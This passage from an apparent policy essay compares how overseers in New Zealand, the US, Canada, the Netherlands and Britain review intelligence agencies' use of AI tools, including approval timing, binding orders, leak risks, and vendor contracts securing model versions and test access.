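New Zealand's Inspector-General can look into most of what the country's two intelligence agencies do, but can only recommend changes. Horsley wrote the 2024 paper on AI rules to prepare for a second report, on how the agencies use AI. Doing the background research first is sensible for a small office because its inspectors then know what to ask for.

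Inspectors general have the best access of the American overseers, but the president can dismiss them. Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025.

### The American board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Early in 2025, Trump pressed its three Democrats to resign and fired Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, who later sued. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican who had worked in the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

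A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the firings of Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board members were illegal. He reasoned that an unlimited power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they are supposed to oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit suspended his decision in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). It then put the case on hold to wait for the Supreme Court, according to a case history of the same name by Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies, as Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reported.

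In November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still calling on the court to protect the board. LeBlanc and Felten could argue that a board which only investigates and advises differs from a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission, but their chances are probably worse than in 2025.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) still publishes reports without a quorum. In October 2024, while it had one, it adopted a policy that lets staff publish some reports when it does not. That December it approved a study of Section 702, which came out in April 2026 without a quorate board ever voting on the result. It is less clear how the board could begin a study of AI tools without a quorum. When it was down to one part-time member in 2017, it could not start new oversight projects, according to internal emails described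 in The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). None of the recent work listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page by autumn 2026 was about AI analysis tools.

Readers disagreed about the value of the April report. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) called it comprehensive and its case for renewing the law strong. A lawyer at the ACLU told Nextgov/FCW that it "should not be taken seriously" because a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns had produced it. A spokesperson replied that the staff were professionals working under rules a full board had adopted.

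The staff have criticised agencies. In another 2026 report, they found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and had little effect on where the bureau put its resources. But Williams has published an article urging Congress to renew Section 702, and she no longer has a colleague who can disagree with her in print. In 2023 the board's majority wanted court approval for searches about Americans, and Williams and one other member dissented. Readers of the 2026 report have to look elsewhere for the kind of opposing argument that the 2023 report included.

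### Canada's review of AI in its security agencies

Canada is attempting the kind of broad review that PCLOB would struggle to start. On 27 October 2025, Marie Deschamps, who chairs NSIRA, notified 13 ministers that NSIRA would examine AI in national security and intelligence work across the government. Her letter, published as NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also went to 22 senior officials, including the heads of the spy agencies, the federal police (RCMP), the Public Health Agency and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency.

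The reviewers are to find out how departments define, use and govern AI, and to set a baseline for later reviews. Definitions matter because a department that does not think of its scoring tool as AI will leave it off every list of AI tools.

Departments must provide whatever the reviewers consider relevant, which can include documents, access to systems, written explanations, briefings, interviews and survey answers. The law entitles NSIRA to classified and legally privileged material, but not to Cabinet confidences, which record ministers' private discussions. Deschamps wrote that the review "may also include independent inspections of some technical systems". Such inspections would matter a lot because survey answers mostly reflect what departments believe about their own tools.

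Some of those tools were new enough that the reviewers could still influence them. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) planned to start a trial of AI for transcription and translation in early 2026, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). *Canada's Spy Watchdog Reviews AI Use Across National Security Agencies* (Werner, 2026) reported that the RCMP welcomed the review as a way to keep public trust.

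NSIRA's web page for the review, last updated in December 2025, listed it as in progress. No findings were publicly known by early December 2026, more than thirteen months after the letter. That is not unusual for a review of this size, but the first published account of some tools may describe versions the agencies have already replaced.

### Approving in advance or inspecting afterwards

Other NSIRA reports have had a similar delay. In September 2026, *Watchdog finds problems with spy service's use of legal authority to commit offences* (Bronskill, 2026) reported NSIRA's finding that CSIS may have broken the law in using a special power to gather information. The operations dated from 2022 and 2023, so the public heard of the problem at least two years and eight months later. Ministers may have known sooner. But if an agency updates a tool every month, an inspector reporting after the same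 delay would be describing a version more than thirty updates old.

An overseer who must approve a tool before it is used can prevent harm, but has only plans and test results to judge it by. Once the tool is running, an inspector can see how it affects people and whether staff follow the rules, but its mistakes may already have harmed some of those people. An overseer who approved a tool may also be a biased inspector later, because they have a reason to find that it works well. Canada gives the two jobs to separate bodies. The Intelligence Commissioner must approve certain ministerial authorisations before they take effect, and the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) reviews what happened afterwards.

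The Dutch have the same division but recently changed the balance. Their intelligence services complained that the TIB's advance approval was too rigid for hacking operations, in which a target may move to another server overnight. A temporary law, in force since July 2024, shifted some control from the TIB to the CTIVD for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. The CTIVD monitors these operations as they run and can order the services to stop them, though ministers can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan.

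The Dutch compromise could suit AI tools, which also change after approval, provided the second body, the CTIVD, reviews them often enough. If the CTIVD had no staff free to monitor an operation, the compromise would only remove a check.

In an emergency, British law lets a minister issue a surveillance warrant without waiting for a judicial commissioner, who then has three working days to approve or refuse it. If the commissioner refuses, the agency has to stop as soon as it reasonably can, and the commissioner can order it to destroy what it collected. An agency that suddenly needed a new translation model during a hostage crisis could likewise start using it at once, notify the overseer that day, and withdraw the model and its results if the overseer refused. This would address most of the concern about delay while still requiring approval.

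### Orders, advice and leaks

Agencies can resist advice even when following it would take little effort, as the FBI did when the Inspector General suggested recording the searches its deputy director refuses to approve. Giving overseers the power to issue binding orders solves this problem, but it also lets unelected officials make the final decision. If an overseer suspends a tool and the agency then misses an attack, the minister will have to answer for a decision someone else made.

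One way to divide responsibility is to let the overseer suspend a tool for, say, 30 days. The minister could lift the suspension earlier, but would have to give written reasons to the legislature's intelligence committee. An elected politician would still make the final decision, but could not do so by ignoring a report.

Agencies also worry about leaks. An inspector who can read the log of the missile-buyer tool learns which companies the agency suspects. A review like Canada's puts a list of many agencies' tools in one office, and that list would be very valuable to a foreign spy. The overseer can reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive files at the agency and copying as little as possible. The agency can log what inspectors open, but its managers should not be able to use that log to work out what the inspectors are investigating.

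In 2024 a federal advisory group urged Canada's security agencies to publish detailed descriptions of the AI they use and plan to use, according to Lethbridge News Now's *National security agencies should detail how they're using AI* (2024). Agencies have answered such requests by pointing out that national security limits what they can disclose. Those limits can justify leaving a tool off a public list, but they aren't a good reason to withhold information about it from NSIRA, which is entitled to see classified material.

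### When a company owns the model

An overseer with full access to an agency's files may still be unable to test a model the agency bought, because the vendor holds many of the records.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What the contract has to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the training data | Vendor | A detailed description, and samples on request |
| Test results and known faults | Vendor | Copies, including faults found after the sale |
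| The model and its earlier versions | Vendor, unless the agency runs its own copy | Every version the agency used, kept as long as the logs of its use |
| Updates, filters and standing instructions | Vendor | Notice before each change |
| Prompts, retrieved documents and outputs | Whoever runs the computers | A complete copy for the agency |
| Reviewers' decisions and later actions | Agency | Nothing |

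Old versions of the model are easy to forget. Suppose a man complains in 2028 about a watch list entry that an analyst based on an AI summary from 2026. If the vendor has deleted the model that produced the summary, the inspector can read the logged summary but can't rerun the prompt on that model.

The contract also has to allow enough testing. If the old and new versions of a translation model make 5 and 8 serious errors on the same 100 passages, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 50 and 80 errors on 1,000 passages, it very probably isn't. Testing several languages this way takes thousands of runs, so the contract should prevent the vendor from limiting them or charging the overseer extra. The vendor also must not keep the test passages, because a model trained on them would do well on the next test even if it hadn't become better at translating other text.

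Vendors can reasonably object that a stolen model could be worth a great deal to a competitor and that some details of its training are trade secrets. Inspectors can guard against theft by testing the model on a secure computer that it never leaves. They can also agree to keep the company's secrets, as long as the agreement lets them report faults to the agency, other overseers and the legislature.

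Without such a contract, an American overseer may have to rely on legal powers that are slow or weak. PCLOB cannot order a company to produce records. A majority of its members can ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena, but the Attorney General belongs to the administration whose agencies the board is checking. The inspector general for the intelligence community can question contractors' staff and demand documents, but neither power guarantees a working copy of the model.

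An agency that buys from several companies needs these rights in every contract, including contracts for products that contain another company's model. The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, while it can still choose a different vendor, so that is the time to show the draft to the overseer. The overseer may notice that the draft gives only the agency a right to test the model.
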